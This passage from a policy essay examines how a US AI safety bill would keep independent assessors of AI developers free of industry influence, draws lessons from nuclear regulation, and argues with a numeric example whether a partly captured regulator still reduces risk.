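Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could license an IVO only if it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence. IVOs would disclose their funding and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that a developer could not suppress an unfavourable one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent, and could recommend changes but not make them.

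The bill bars a developer from making an auditor's fee depend on the result when the auditor checks that the developer followed its own framework. It does not repeat that ban for IVOs, which judge whether the framework is good enough, although the Under Secretary could add it through the conflict-of-interest rules. Even with a ban, a developer could pay the agreed fee for an unwelcome report and hire another IVO the next year. To stop developers from replacing IVOs this way, the Under Secretary would have to assign the IVOs and pay them from a common fund. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, which Congress could raise to cover the assessments.

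The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If officials did this often, and chose a different IVO each time, they could raise the chance of catching a lenient IVO well above the 10% in the example. Paying the second IVO a bonus for every serious fault the first had missed, as companies pay outside hackers who find flaws in their software, would make competition between IVOs reward strictness.

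These independence tests apply to the IVOs but not to the officials who license them. An Under Secretary who hoped for a job at a developer could license lenient assessors. General ethics law restricts some lobbying by former officials but does not stop them from joining a company they regulated. The bill also exempts IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders would have to rely on the redacted copies that developers publish.

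Developers would not choose their own judges if public examiners worked inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The examiners would learn things that are not in any written report, but they might also come to see the company's problems as their own. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and limits how many years they can stay there to prevent this. Even with inspectors on site, their superiors may not act firmly. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for a safety inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to limit the owner's financial loss.

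Publishing reasons would help most when an agency sets the limit itself. The agency could state the level it chose, the evidence it used, which companies supplied that evidence and why it rejected a stricter level. Outsiders could then see whether it based the limit on public risk or on developers' convenience. Publishing this would take few resources.

### Is a partly captured regulator better than none?

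Developers already decide alone how much risk to accept. Even a regulator that listened to them too much might therefore be an improvement, if the official limit constrained the most reckless developer and left the others' behaviour unchanged.

In the earlier example of ten developers, A accounts for almost all of the 1.01% yearly chance of an attack. Suppose a regulator, under pressure from the industry, adopts a lax ceiling of 0.1% a year for each developer. If A obeys it and the others stay as they are, the total falls to about 0.11% a year, so even this lax ceiling removes nearly nine-tenths of the risk.

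But the ceiling now gives the nine careful developers an official justification for relaxing their safeguards. Strict safeguards lose them customers, so competition would push them towards the ceiling. If all ten developers reached it, the total risk would be about 1% a year, almost exactly what it was without a regulator.

Official approval of a lax limit could leave the public worse off than before, because people act on official assurance. Banks held less capital against securities because the ratings were high. Hospitals and power companies might give an approved model more access than an unapproved one, and legislators might drop a stricter bill because the problem seemed solved. Approval could also make developers less afraid of lawsuits. Each of these changes would add risk that a lax limit would not remove.

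A partly captured regulator is therefore more likely to be an improvement if it can tighten the limit easily, must publish its reasons, and leaves stricter state laws and victims' right to sue in place. It should not endorse a level it has not examined, so if it has only the companies' own figures, it would do better to publish them as a description of current practice than to call them acceptable.
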